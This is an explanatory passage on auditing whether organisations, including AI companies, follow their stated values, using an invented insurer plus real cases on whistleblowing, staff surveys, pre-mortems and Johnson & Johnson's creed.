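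On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a security risk. At the hearing in May, both judges who later formed the majority had stressed how unpredictable such models are, and one called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would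 probably agree to rehear the case.

Neither ruling changes the code for Anthropic's decision. The judges were deciding whether the government's response was lawful, and Anthropic would have followed its value at a cost even if every court had sided with the Pentagon.

The code a decision receives depends heavily on how the reviewers word the value. The Future of Life Institute's panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between Claude and an American strike on a school in Iran that killed around 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision. Anthropic kept to its two written limits. A reviewer who worded the value as preventing harm from military AI would need to know what Claude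 did in that strike, and might code Anthropic's wider military work as a breach.

It is also a single, famous case. In the same month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. To estimate how often Anthropic's values prevail, an auditor would need the conflict cases that never reached a newspaper or a court, and only the people who work there know about most of those.

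## What staff can reveal about how decisions are made

The decision record for the AI agents at Marlow, the invented insurer, lists two options: buy the $5 automated review, or keep paying people. A claims analyst remembers a third, which was to give the agents only dental claims for three months and monitor the refusals. The analyst never proposed it because the head of claims opened the first meeting by saying the launch date was settled. A security engineer objected by email to giving the agents access to payments but withdrew the objection after a phone call, so anyone reading the file would think the engineer had been persuaded.

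An audit can only use what people wrote down, so it misses options that nobody proposed, objections that people dropped, and pressure that managers applied in conversation. Marlow can ask staff about these in an anonymous survey, in interviews with people who lost an argument, and in exit interviews. It can also count the concerns that staff raise and track what became of them. A survey gives a rough idea of how common these things are, while interviews are better for finding out how they happened.

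### Questions about events

In many staff surveys, people rate how far they agree with a statement such as "I believe in our values". Agreeing is easy, and nobody can check the answer. These ratings also tend to reflect people's espoused theory, meaning the principles they say guide their actions, which may differ from the ones that do. To answer a question about a specific event, people have to recall what happened, and others can usually check their account against dates, drafts and witnesses.

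| Question for Marlow's staff (invented) | What the reviewer does with a "yes" |
|---|---|
| In the past six months, did a safety concern change a launch? Which launch? | Looks for the change in the decision record |
| Since the agents went live, did you have an objection that you kept to yourself? What stopped you? | Groups the reasons, such as fear, lack of time or earlier concerns that went nowhere |
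| Did anyone ask you to soften or delay a finding before it reached the person deciding? | Compares the drafts |
| Did you think of a safer option that nobody proposed? | Prices the option as it stood at the time |
| The last time you raised a concern, did anyone tell you what happened to it? | Checks the log of concerns |

These questions have weaknesses. People often remember an event as more recent than it was, so "since the agents went live" works better than "in the past six months" for anyone who remembers the launch. If sixty people say that a concern changed a launch, they may all mean the same launch, so the reviewer should count launches as well as people. A "no" is hard to interpret by itself, because perhaps no launch needed changing.

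### People who lost an argument

The rejected proposals and unanswered warnings in the decision audit are a good source of names for interviews. The interviewer shows each person the decision record and asks what is missing, who answered the objection, what reason they gave, and who else disagreed but kept quiet. The last question often leads to people the file doesn't name.

Someone may have lost an argument because their proposal was a bad one, rather than because the organisation ignored its values, and people tend to remember their own ideas as better than they were. The interviewer should put the same questions to whoever won, and look for an email or a calendar entry that supports one account over the other. If the security engineer's withdrawal came eleven minutes after a call from the head of claims, Marlow has grounds to ask what they said.

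Staff may speak more openly in exit interviews because they no longer need a promotion, although they may still need a reference. Somebody outside the leaver's department should hold the interview, and a second conversation six months later may be franker. The company must also leave people free to talk. OpenAI had threatened in its exit agreements to take away equity that departing staff had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms in 2024 after a public outcry. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) described an open letter from June that year, in which current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies not to retaliate against people who disclose risks after other routes have failed. About half of the signatories stayed anonymous.

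### Low response, fear and loyalty

Suppose 1,200 of Marlow's 3,000 staff answer the survey, and 90 of them (7.5%) report dropping an objection under pressure. Any number of the other 1,800 might have done the same, so the true share of staff could be anything from 3% (90 of 3,000) to 63% (1,890 of 3,000). Staff who didn't answer may be frightened, but they may also be busy or have nothing to report, so Marlow cannot tell whether 7.5% is too high or too low.

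A small follow-up helps more than another reminder to everyone. An outside survey firm can record who has replied while storing the answers separately. It picks 100 of the 1,800 non-respondents at random and keeps contacting them until all 100 have answered that one question. If 15 say yes, the estimate for all 1,800 is 270, which brings the total to 360, or 12% of staff.

Survey results can identify people even after names are removed. If Marlow reports eight "yes" answers in a department of 25, and seven among the 24 who work in its main office, readers can work out that the remaining person answered "yes". Marlow should set a minimum group size, perhaps ten, and also apply it to the people left over when one reported group is subtracted from another. It should paraphrase written comments, because colleagues recognise each other's phrases.

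For the most sensitive questions, Marlow could use randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. In one later version, each person flips a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't reveal anyone's true answer. If 720 of the 1,200 say "yes", about 600 of those answers are due to the coin. The other 120 come from the 600 or so people who answered honestly, which makes 20%. That is well above the 7.5% who admitted it when asked directly, and would suggest that many people had hidden it. The coin flips make the estimate less precise, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points instead of 1.5. The method also fails if people distrust it and say "no" whatever the coin shows.

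Loyalty is harder to design around. Staff may protect a manager they like, or worry about the value of their shares. They can answer more easily when asked what happened but not who did it. Loyal people can also be excellent witnesses, since many of them stayed and argued when others would have left.

### When nobody reports a concern

Zero reports might mean that nothing went wrong, or that staff are afraid to report, don't know how, or think it is pointless. Marlow can tell these apart only by comparing the number of reports with other evidence. Its audit found 15 breaches of the promise of human review in a year, so if the reporting line received no reports that year, it failed to catch any of them.

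More reports from staff can be a good sign. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed records from NAVEX, which runs reporting lines for other companies. Firms whose staff used the line more tended to have fewer lawsuits and smaller fines later. Well-run firms may simply have both more reports and less trouble, but the correlation is a reason not to reward managers for keeping the number of reports low.

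Marlow should also separate concerns it has closed from concerns it has resolved. Suppose staff raise 40 concerns in a year and managers close 36. If only 20 of the people who raised those 36 agree that somebody dealt with the problem, and nine concerns changed a decision, then reporting "90% closed" would make Marlow's response look better than it was.

### Ethical fading

Some people have nothing to report because they never saw a choice as an ethical one. Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick called this ethical fading in a 2004 paper of that name. They argued that people deceive themselves, often without effort, into overlooking the moral side of a decision, which lets them act in their own interest and still think of themselves as decent. Euphemisms make this easier, and so does repetition, because each small step looks much like the last.

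An experiment the same two researchers published in 1999 shows how a well-meant rule can contribute. Participants played managers in an industry that had agreed to limit its pollution. Those who faced weak inspections and small fines kept the agreement less often than those who faced no inspections, and were more likely to see the choice as a business decision. They seem to have treated the fine as the price of breaking the agreement. Marlow might get the same result if it charged departments $50 for each late review.

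Staff at Marlow might call closing a doubtful claim as "incomplete" "queue hygiene". A handler who does it forty times a week will truthfully answer "no" to "Have you seen anything unethical?" The survey should instead describe the conduct in neutral words, by asking "Did you close a claim as incomplete without asking the customer for the missing document?" New staff are worth interviewing in their first three months, before they adopt the office vocabulary.

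The interviews can also test for fading directly. Marlow takes the conflict cases from its audit and asks the managers involved what they had been choosing between. If a manager describes only cost and speed, either the value never entered the decision or the manager would rather not discuss it. Both are problems, but the first calls for a prompt when managers are making the decision, and the second for a closer investigation.

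### Kaptein's survey of ethics programmes

In *The Effectiveness of Ethics Programs* (2015), Muel Kaptein, a Dutch scholar of business ethics, used staff reports to compare the parts of companies' ethics programmes. Roughly 5,000 people working in the United States reported which of nine components their employer had, such as a code, training or a reporting line, and how often they had seen misconduct. They saw less misconduct where the programme had more components. The components most strongly associated with less misconduct were policies that hold people accountable, monitoring and auditing, and investigating and correcting misconduct. Screening job applicants showed no association with how much misconduct staff saw.

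This pattern fits the idea that follow-through matters more than wording, but it does not show that adding an audit would reduce misconduct. Kaptein questioned people only once, so the survey cannot show whether the programmes came before the differences in misconduct. Good management may also produce both thorough programmes and honest staff. The same people described the programme and the misconduct, so the halo effect may explain part of the link. People also report only the misconduct they recognise, and ethical fading can stop them recognising it. A good programme might therefore look worse in a survey because it taught staff to notice more misconduct. A stronger test would introduce programme components in randomly chosen departments first, and measure misconduct from files as well as from memory.

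### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

In 2023, Sanna Ali and colleagues published *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, based on interviews with people whose job was to bring ethics into technology companies' AI work. They found that policy was disconnected from practice, and described the obstacles these staff faced. Work was scheduled around product launches, so ethical review looked like delay. Managers rewarded measurable results, which the benefits of ethical review rarely are. Many of the staff had little formal authority and had to persuade one team at a time, so they relied on relationships that frequent reorganisations broke up. Raising a problem was personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

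Ali's interviewees described the industry before the current laws and safety frameworks, and people who take ethics jobs may notice obstacles that others don't. Still, newer work has produced similar findings. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues found unclear escalation routes in 2025, and Akbar and colleagues' respondents considered named leaders important. Neither study measured what happened to people who spoke up, which matters most to employees who are nervous about doing so.

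### Protection before the first question

Staff will judge a survey or reporting line by what happened to the last person who used one, so protections have to be in place first. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded that Anthropic had no public whistleblower policy in November 2025, though it had described three internal channels. Anthropic has since published a policy on reporting noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and preventing retaliation, and still listed it beside the RSP on December 2, 2026. California's SB 53, which requires annual reviews by large developers, also gives some of their staff legal protection.

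| Step | A rule already in force | Marlow's version (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Say what staff can report | SB 53 covers specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, and breaches of the Act. Anthropic's policy covers suspected breaches of the RSP | Any suspected breach of a stated value, including in a budget or contract |
| 2. Say whom the rules protect | SB 53 protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | All employees and contractors, and leavers for two years |
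| 3. Offer an anonymous route | Anthropic uses NAVEX | An outside service, whose form warns users if only a few people could know the facts |
| 4. Choose who receives reports | Anthropic's go to its Responsible Scaling Officer | The chair of the board's risk committee, or an outside lawyer if the report concerns the chair |
| 5. Tell the person what happened | SB 53 requires monthly updates | The same, through the anonymous service |
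| 6. Tell the board | SB 53 requires reports to officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out anyone accused | Quarterly, with counts of concerns raised, resolved and still open |
| 7. Make retaliation hard to hide | Under SB 53, the employer may have to prove that it had independent reasons | An outside lawyer checks the written reasons before Marlow dismisses anyone who raised a concern in the past year |

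In the seventh step, the law applies a test close to the counterfactual test. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A developer that keeps no record of its reasons will struggle to meet this demanding standard.

Both sets of rules are narrow in scope. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that Anthropic's document is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. An employee who thought the company had broken its limits on military use might therefore need a different channel. SB 53 lets staff go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but not to journalists or outside safety evaluators.

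Publishing a whistleblowing policy does not show that anyone uses it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports a call for "Level 2 transparency", in which companies publish how often staff use internal channels and how each case ends. At the time, OpenAI was the only major AI company with a public policy, and it had not committed to publishing those figures. OpenAI later updated its policy, and Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* suggests that this could pressure other AI companies to do the same.

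### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety teams, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it. On October 8 the three published a four-page letter disputing the company's reasons.

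Korbak, Balesni and Wang each said OpenAI gave a different reason for firing them, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak said the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI complained that Balesni talked too much with outside safety organisations and implied a leak of intellectual property, which Balesni denied. Wang said the stated reason was Wang's access to an executive's email, which OpenAI had granted for recruiting and the IT department had not removed when asked. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the three also denied leaking concerns to the press about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term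 corporate interests.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader agreed "strongly" with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators, and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The company says in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not said publicly what each person did.

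Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a rule on confidential information and still lose their job mainly because they annoyed a manager by talking to an evaluator. A reviewer would want to see the policy as it stood at the time, the access logs, the investigation's findings and any earlier warnings. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated staff who mishandled similar information for reasons unrelated to safety. The company's explanation would look weak if those people kept their jobs, and the researchers' explanation would look weak if OpenAI had dismissed them too.

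OpenAI may have good reasons for saying little, since details could expose confidential material or harm the three people's reputations. But its silence makes any later staff survey less reliable. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raises concerns "could be next, without being told why". Employees who believe this will keep quiet even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. The company could test the letter's claim that staff are afraid to speak up by comparing the number of concerns raised before and after October, and by having an outside firm ask staff what concerns they have withheld. An independent lawyer could also read the investigation's file and publish a conclusion without the details.

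### What departures and leaks can establish

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers publicly left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and criticised its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Sharma's remark is directly relevant to a values review, but an outsider cannot check it because it names no decision. Hitzig's criticism concerns a specific decision, so a reviewer could ask which values OpenAI's managers considered when they made it.

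Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention. Coxon left over safety concerns, and NPR reports that the Hugging Face break-in, at a rival company, contributed to the decision. A resignation like that may reflect a judgment about the whole industry at least as much as a broken promise by the employer. Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that Coxon's concerns were sincere, but Coxon could still be wrong about the risk.

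The number of departures can easily mislead. If Marlow has 40 security staff and loses 12% of its employees in a normal year, it should expect about five of the 40 to leave. Chance alone would produce seven or more departures in about one year in five, though seven might make headlines. The reasons people give are often more informative than the count, especially if several leavers describe the same decision without having spoken to each other. Leavers can explain their own reasons better than former colleagues can. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on publishing research about risk, but could only guess why others had gone. Fortune (2024) also reported that Miles Brundage, on leaving OpenAI that year, complained of its growing limits on what he could publish. Because this complaint was about Brundage's own work, a reviewer could check it against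 drafts and approval emails.

Leaks and anonymous interviews have a similar problem. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. The article relies on three former employees and two people familiar with the company, which has more than 5,000 staff. Five people can establish that a disagreement exists but not how many staff share their view, and people who have left or who talk to reporters are probably unhappier than average. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre, which is equally hard to check.

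A leaked document, by contrast, could establish a breach on its own, whatever the leaker's motives, provided it was authentic and complete. An example would be a memo in which a manager told a team to drop a safety test to meet a launch date. Marlow's reviewers should treat a departure or a leak as a lead, and ask which decision it concerns, when that decision was made and who else was present.

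## Rehearsing decisions about risks that have not arrived

Audits and interviews cover decisions already made, so they can't show how Marlow, the invented insurer, would apply its promise of human review to a risk it has never faced. The UK government's communications service had few past cases to show what might go wrong with Assist, a generative AI tool it built for use across government, so its staff wrote scenarios, as Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) describes. In one, a manager called Sarah has to check an AI tool's scores for job applicants before choosing whom to interview. The scores all look plausible, and she changes none of them. If every hiring manager does the same, the check becomes a formality without anyone deciding that it should.

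A scenario like this can alert Marlow to a risk, but to learn what its managers would do about it, Marlow has to put them in the scenario and make them choose.

### Running the exercise

A trigger or a fixed review date can start the exercise, which has six steps.

1. Choose a plausible risk, preferably one that could reach the board within two years. Someone who won't take part should write the scenario, because participants tend to write problems they already know how to solve.
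2. Make the value costly. The scenario should be a conflict case, with a sum of money, a deadline and a colleague who will be annoyed.
3. Have each participant write down a choice and the reasons for it before anyone speaks. Otherwise most of the room may wait to hear what the chief executive thinks.
4. Reveal further facts in stages, with a new written choice after each. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes something similar for people who approve AI systems. An expert prepares changes to the situation, such as halving the number of human overseers, and withholds them until the session.
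5. Record which value changed which choice. If a participant names a value, the facilitator asks what that person would have chosen without it.
6. Keep the sheets, and compare them with the real decision if it ever comes. The same proposal has decision-makers write down a prediction and their confidence in it before each result arrives from a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

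Miller and Rosenblum (2017) ran exercises in government in which participants imagined that a plan had failed. They kept no written record, partly because a leak could undermine support for the plan. Marlow has the same worry, since a journalist could report that its executives calmly discussed how to drop a promise to patients. But the sixth step is impossible without the sheets, so Marlow could have an outside lawyer hold them and give the board only the totals and the reasons, without names.

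### A vendor's offer to Marlow

Marlow pays a vendor $4 million a year to run its claims agents. In the exercise, the vendor offers to cut its price by 30%, or $1.2 million, if no person reviews refusals of claims below $500. Half of the 4,000 yearly requests for review are about claims that small, so Marlow would also save $200,000 on reviewers. Keeping the promise would therefore cost $1.4 million a year.

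The facilitator randomly splits twelve executives into two groups of six and prints the stated value at the top of one group's papers. Four people in that group refuse the offer, compared with two in the other group.

Marlow's result does not show that seeing the value doubled the number of refusals. Fisher's exact test, a method for small samples, can be used to check how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. Suppose the reminder had no effect, so that the same six people would have refused whichever papers they received. There are 924 ways to pick six of the twelve executives for the first group, and 400 of them put three refusers in each group. The other 524 produce a gap at least as large as Marlow's, in one direction or the other. The two-sided p-value is therefore 524/924, or about 0.57, so chance alone would produce such a gap more often than not.

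Even five refusals against one would give a p-value of 0.08. If the reminder raised refusals from a third to two thirds, Marlow would need about 80 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and it doesn't have 80 executives. So the result isn't evidence that the reminder is useless, either. All twelve executives already knew about the promise, so the comparison measures only the effect of having it on the page.

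The reasons they wrote down are more useful.

| Choice and main reason (invented) | Value shown first | Value not shown | What Marlow could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, because of the promise | 2 | 1 | Ask how large a saving would change their minds |
| Refuse, because of regulators or bad publicity | 2 | 1 | Ask what they would choose if the regulator approved |
| Accept, because the promise was never meant for small claims | 2 | 1 | Have the board settle what "every customer" covers |
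| Accept, without mentioning human review | 0 | 3 | Add a question about the promise to the approval form |

Only three of the six refusals were based on the value. Three executives read the promise as excluding small claims, although its wording does not support this. The organisation is better off discovering that misreading before a real vendor calls. The three who never mentioned human review may be showing ethical fading, in which people overlook the moral side of a choice. All three were in the group that did not see the value, but a split that uneven could easily occur by chance.

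Next, the facilitator reveals that careful reviewers would overturn about 200 of the 2,000 small refusals that customers contest each year. Two executives switch from accepting to refusing, so Marlow should put that number in the papers for any real decision of this kind. Then the executives learn that a competitor has taken the same offer and cut its premiums, and three of the eight who now refuse switch to accepting. These three executives' support for the promise evidently depended on what competitors did, a condition none of them had written on the first sheet.

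### What people predict and what they do

The choices on the sheets are predictions by people who have nothing at stake. In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) measured how much such predictions can differ from what people actually do. They asked 197 young women to imagine interviewing for a research assistant job with a man who asked three sexually harassing questions, including "Do people find you desirable?" Of these women, 68% wrote that they would refuse to answer at least one question, and 28% that they would walk out or confront the man rudely.

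The psychologists then advertised such a job and had trained interviewers ask 25 applicants the same questions. The applicants believed the interview was real. All 25 answered every question, and nobody walked out. Nine politely asked why the interviewer wanted to know, but most of them waited until the end of the interview. With no refusals among 25 people, the true refusal rate could be as high as 13% by Wilson's method, which Marlow used in its audit.

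Of the women who imagined the interview, 27% expected to be angry and 2% expected to be afraid. Of those who sat through it, 16% reported anger and 40% reported some fear. The more afraid they were, the less likely they were to challenge the interviewer, whereas anger made no measurable difference. The women in the first group seem to have predicted their conduct from an emotion that few of them would have felt.

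These were two different groups of women, and those who only imagined the interview had not applied for a job. Executives also have more power than a job applicant and more time to think, so the gap at Marlow may well be smaller. But an executive whose boss has promised investors lower costs has something to lose by objecting, and may not feel that risk in a training room.

A later set of studies, *Double Victimization*, suggests a partial remedy. Participants' predictions came closer to how victims of harassment actually behave when they had first thought about the motives that victims usually feel and outsiders forget. Marlow could therefore have each executive begin by writing down how refusing the vendor would affect their bonus, budget and standing with the chief executive. It should still assume that the exercise overstates how many would refuse a real offer. If the offer arrives a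 year later and four of the six who refused on their first sheet vote to accept it, Marlow will have a rough measure of that overstatement.

### The pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, participants assume that a plan has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method and sets out the procedure in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Once the team knows the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down possible reasons, especially those that would normally be impolitic to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until all the reasons have been recorded. The project manager later reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

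Klein describes a session about software for military air-campaign planners. A team member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting said that one algorithm would take hours to run on laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. Marlow's leader could announce that it is December 2028, that a newspaper has shown that the promise of human review was worthless, and that everyone has five minutes to explain how it happened. Somebody may then mention the ninety-second reviews.

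Klein supports the method with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on "prospective hindsight", which means imagining that an event has already happened. Jason Collins points out in *The premortem* that people who took an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein therefore overstates the result when he says that prospective hindsight improved people's ability to identify reasons correctly by 30%.

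In *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, Rollier and Turner (1992) had 64 people with long business experience each write two plans, one looking ahead to an imagined future and one looking back on it as if it had happened. The planners wrote an average of 15.0 statements looking back and 13.5 looking ahead. Two retired planning executives scored the plans on 18 questions about quality, and the scores did not differ significantly on any of them. However, the imagined futures were successes, so the study tested hindsight more than imagining failure.

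Later trials of the full pre-mortem are more encouraging. In 2016, Gallop and Bischoff randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to small teams, which looked for risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. According to Jason Collins, compared with teams that brainstormed, those that held a pre-mortem found more risks that an expert panel judged both creative and plausible. The thesis *Improving Planning* reports that teams drawn from 52 army cadets made fewer errors in field exercises after a pre-mortem than after the standard military method. In a second experiment, participants found no more reasons for failure with a pre-mortem than by imagining the worst case, but in a third they found more. The benefit may come largely from making people look for failure at all.

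In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) presents work with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less overconfident, but they were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. They also blamed more of the failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, than people who imagined succeeding. This side effect matters particularly for a values review, because Marlow's executives might likewise fill their lists with dishonest vendors and hostile journalists. Marlow could require every list to include at least one decision that its writer would have made, though nobody seems to have tested whether that helps.

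### The Credo Challenge

The best-known corporate exercise of this kind took place at Johnson & Johnson, the American healthcare company. "Our Credo", which had hung on its office walls since 1943, described a higher duty to mothers and everyone else who used its products. James Burke, who ran the company from 1976, worried that managers saw the credo as an important old document of little use in making decisions. Magzter's *What Was Volkswagen Thinking*, an article from The Atlantic, describes Burke gathering more than 20 senior people in a room and telling them, "If we’re not going to live by it, let’s tear it off the wall."

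That article dates the meeting to 1979, but Johnson & Johnson says that Burke organised the first Credo Challenge meetings in 1975. Both may be right, because Burke held a series of them. Faster Than Normal's *Seven Deaths in September* adds that managers debated the creed line by line, including whether following it would sometimes damage the business. Johnson & Johnson says they overwhelmingly decided to keep the creed.

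Burke gave his managers the option of discarding the creed. But they had to answer in front of him and each other, and he was one of the creed's strongest supporters, so voting to discard it would have taken some courage. They were also judging the creed as a whole rather than deciding specific cases. If each had privately written down what to do about, say, a profitable drug with a rare side effect, the company could have compared those answers with its later conduct.

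Johnson & Johnson later added regular checks. Feloni (2018), in *All Executives at Johnson & Johnson Are Annually Measured Against a 75-year-old Essay*, reports that all staff take part in an annual survey that gives senior leaders "credo scores" for how well they follow the creed. The halo effect can raise a popular leader's score. Top executives also work through case studies in regular "credo sessions", which are closer to Marlow's exercise.

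### Tylenol and talc

In autumn 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after somebody put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, Johnson & Johnson's leading painkiller. The company recalled about 31 million bottles at a cost of roughly $100 million. People often credit the company's creed for that decision. Michael Bzdak, a director at the company, says in Roland Berger's *A recipe for long-term success in times of change* that the creed "made it easy to take the decision".

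The counterfactual test is whether the same managers would have left the capsules on sale without a creed. They had other strong reasons for a recall. Within days, officials were warning the public not to take Tylenol, shops were clearing their shelves and sales were collapsing. The company at first withdrew only particular batches, then extended the recall nationwide on October 5, after a poisoning in California involving a different poison. Managers who cared only about lawsuits and the brand might well have done the same, and Tylenol regained most of its market share within about a year.

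Some evidence also suggests that the creed mattered. Burke later said that federal officials had advised against a national recall, partly because it might encourage imitators. If so, the company did more than the authorities wanted. But Burke had the most reason to present the story favourably, and he said this years after the outcome was known. Bzdak's claim that the creed made the decision easy is more modest than the popular version, and more plausible. Managers who had recently argued over the creed may have agreed faster on a recall that most companies would have ordered eventually.

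The company's record on talcum powder is much less flattering. Reuters reported in 2018 that, according to internal documents, some tests between 1971 and the early 2000s had found small amounts of asbestos in the company's talc. In 1976, Johnson & Johnson assured the US drug regulator that tests had detected no asbestos in samples from 1972 and 1973. According to Reuters, the company did not mention that three laboratories had found asbestos in its talc between 1972 and 1975. If the company's date for the first Credo Challenge is right, its leaders gave this assurance within about a year of deciding that the creed still applied.

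Tens of thousands of people have sued, most of them claiming that the powder gave them cancer. Johnson & Johnson says its talc is safe, contained no asbestos and does not cause cancer, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers have misrepresented its documents. Juries have reached different verdicts. The company stopped selling talc-based baby powder in North America in 2020 and worldwide in 2023, citing falling demand and misinformation. Lawsuits are allegations, so a reviewer should not code talc as a breach merely because many people have sued. The 1976 assurance is a better subject for an audit, because it was a specific decision that left documents.

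The two cases suggest that a creed is most likely to be tested when a risk is slow to cause harm and not publicly known. The Tylenol deaths were sudden and public, and an outsider had caused them, so the company could withdraw the product without admitting fault. Any harm from talc would have taken decades to appear, and disclosing the test results would have cast doubt on the company's own product when nobody outside knew about them. A company could therefore behave admirably in a well-known crisis and still fail to follow the same creed when handling a laboratory report that few people read.

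In 2009, contractors working for the company's McNeil division quietly bought faulty packs of the painkiller Motrin from shops, without announcing a recall. Chief Executive magazine contrasted Burke's response to the Tylenol deaths with the company's conduct under a later leader, William Weldon, and concluded that the company had "lost its way". Marlow should rehearse at least one slow, private problem, such as an internal test showing that the agents wrongly refuse more claims from people who write poor English.

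### Recent exercises with AI

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation routinely use structured methods to study accidents that haven't happened. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that such methods, including scenario analysis, are not yet widely used to assess AI risks. Few public reports describe AI companies rehearsing a crisis, and even fewer describe what changed as a result.

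In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two tabletop exercises, in which about 150 people from government and industry talked through their responses to an imagined attack on AI systems. The agency used what it learned to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and government should share information about AI security incidents. The exercises therefore changed a procedure, but they were not designed to test whether a company would put a stated value ahead of money.

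*Dark Speculation* (2025) cites work by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who drew on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and companies competing to develop AI. The facilitators repeatedly saw races between players destabilise the game. This is a useful warning for any company that has promised to put safety before speed. But players can take risks in a game that they would not take at work, and the facilitators reported patterns they had noticed, without a comparison group.

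*Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes a pilot workshop on governing AI systems in which groups of experts looked for ways to misuse a proposed capability and later worked on fixing the problems they had found. The organisers thought that announcing the whole sequence at the start made people more candid about the risks, because they knew that finding a weakness would not automatically end the proposal. This is also an impression from a pilot, but the practice is easy to copy. Marlow's facilitator could say at the outset that the last hour is for finding a version of the vendor's offer that keeps the promise, such as a smaller discount with human review of every contested refusal. The facilitator should still collect the first written choices before that hour begins, or executives may avoid the hard choice by assuming that they will find a compromise later.

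## Who conducts the review and what they can stop

Marlow, the invented insurer, now knows of 24 decisions in one year that broke its promise of human review. The head of claims made or approved most of them. If the head of claims also ran the review, it would probably be well informed and lenient. An outside lawyer would have less reason to be lenient, but might not know which files to ask for. Even an informed, independent reviewer achieves little if managers can accept the report and carry on as before.

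### Six kinds of reviewer

Reviewers differ in what they can see, how much staff and money they have, whether they can delay or stop a decision, whether they can publish their findings, and how easily the people under review can remove them. The table shows the usual arrangements, though organisations vary.

| Reviewer | Access to information | Staff and money | Power to delay or stop | Freedom to publish | Protection from removal |
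|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Full, including what nobody wrote down | Ample, but needed for other work | Full | Only what the company approves | None against their own superiors |
| Internal audit | Broad | Its own team and budget | Usually none | Reports inside the company | The board approves the dismissal of its head |
| Ethics board | What executives choose to show it | A few meetings a year | None | Varies, though members can resign in public | None, since the company can dissolve it |
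| Board committee | Broad, though executives prepare the papers | Part-time directors, sometimes with staff | Whatever the board delegates | Rare | Moderate, since the full board can replace members |
| Trust | Briefings | A few trustees | Mostly indirect, through choosing directors | Depends on its terms | Strong, unless shareholders can change its terms |
| Outside assessor | What the contract allows | Specialists, often at the company's expense | None | Often subject to redaction | Little, since the company need not renew the contract |

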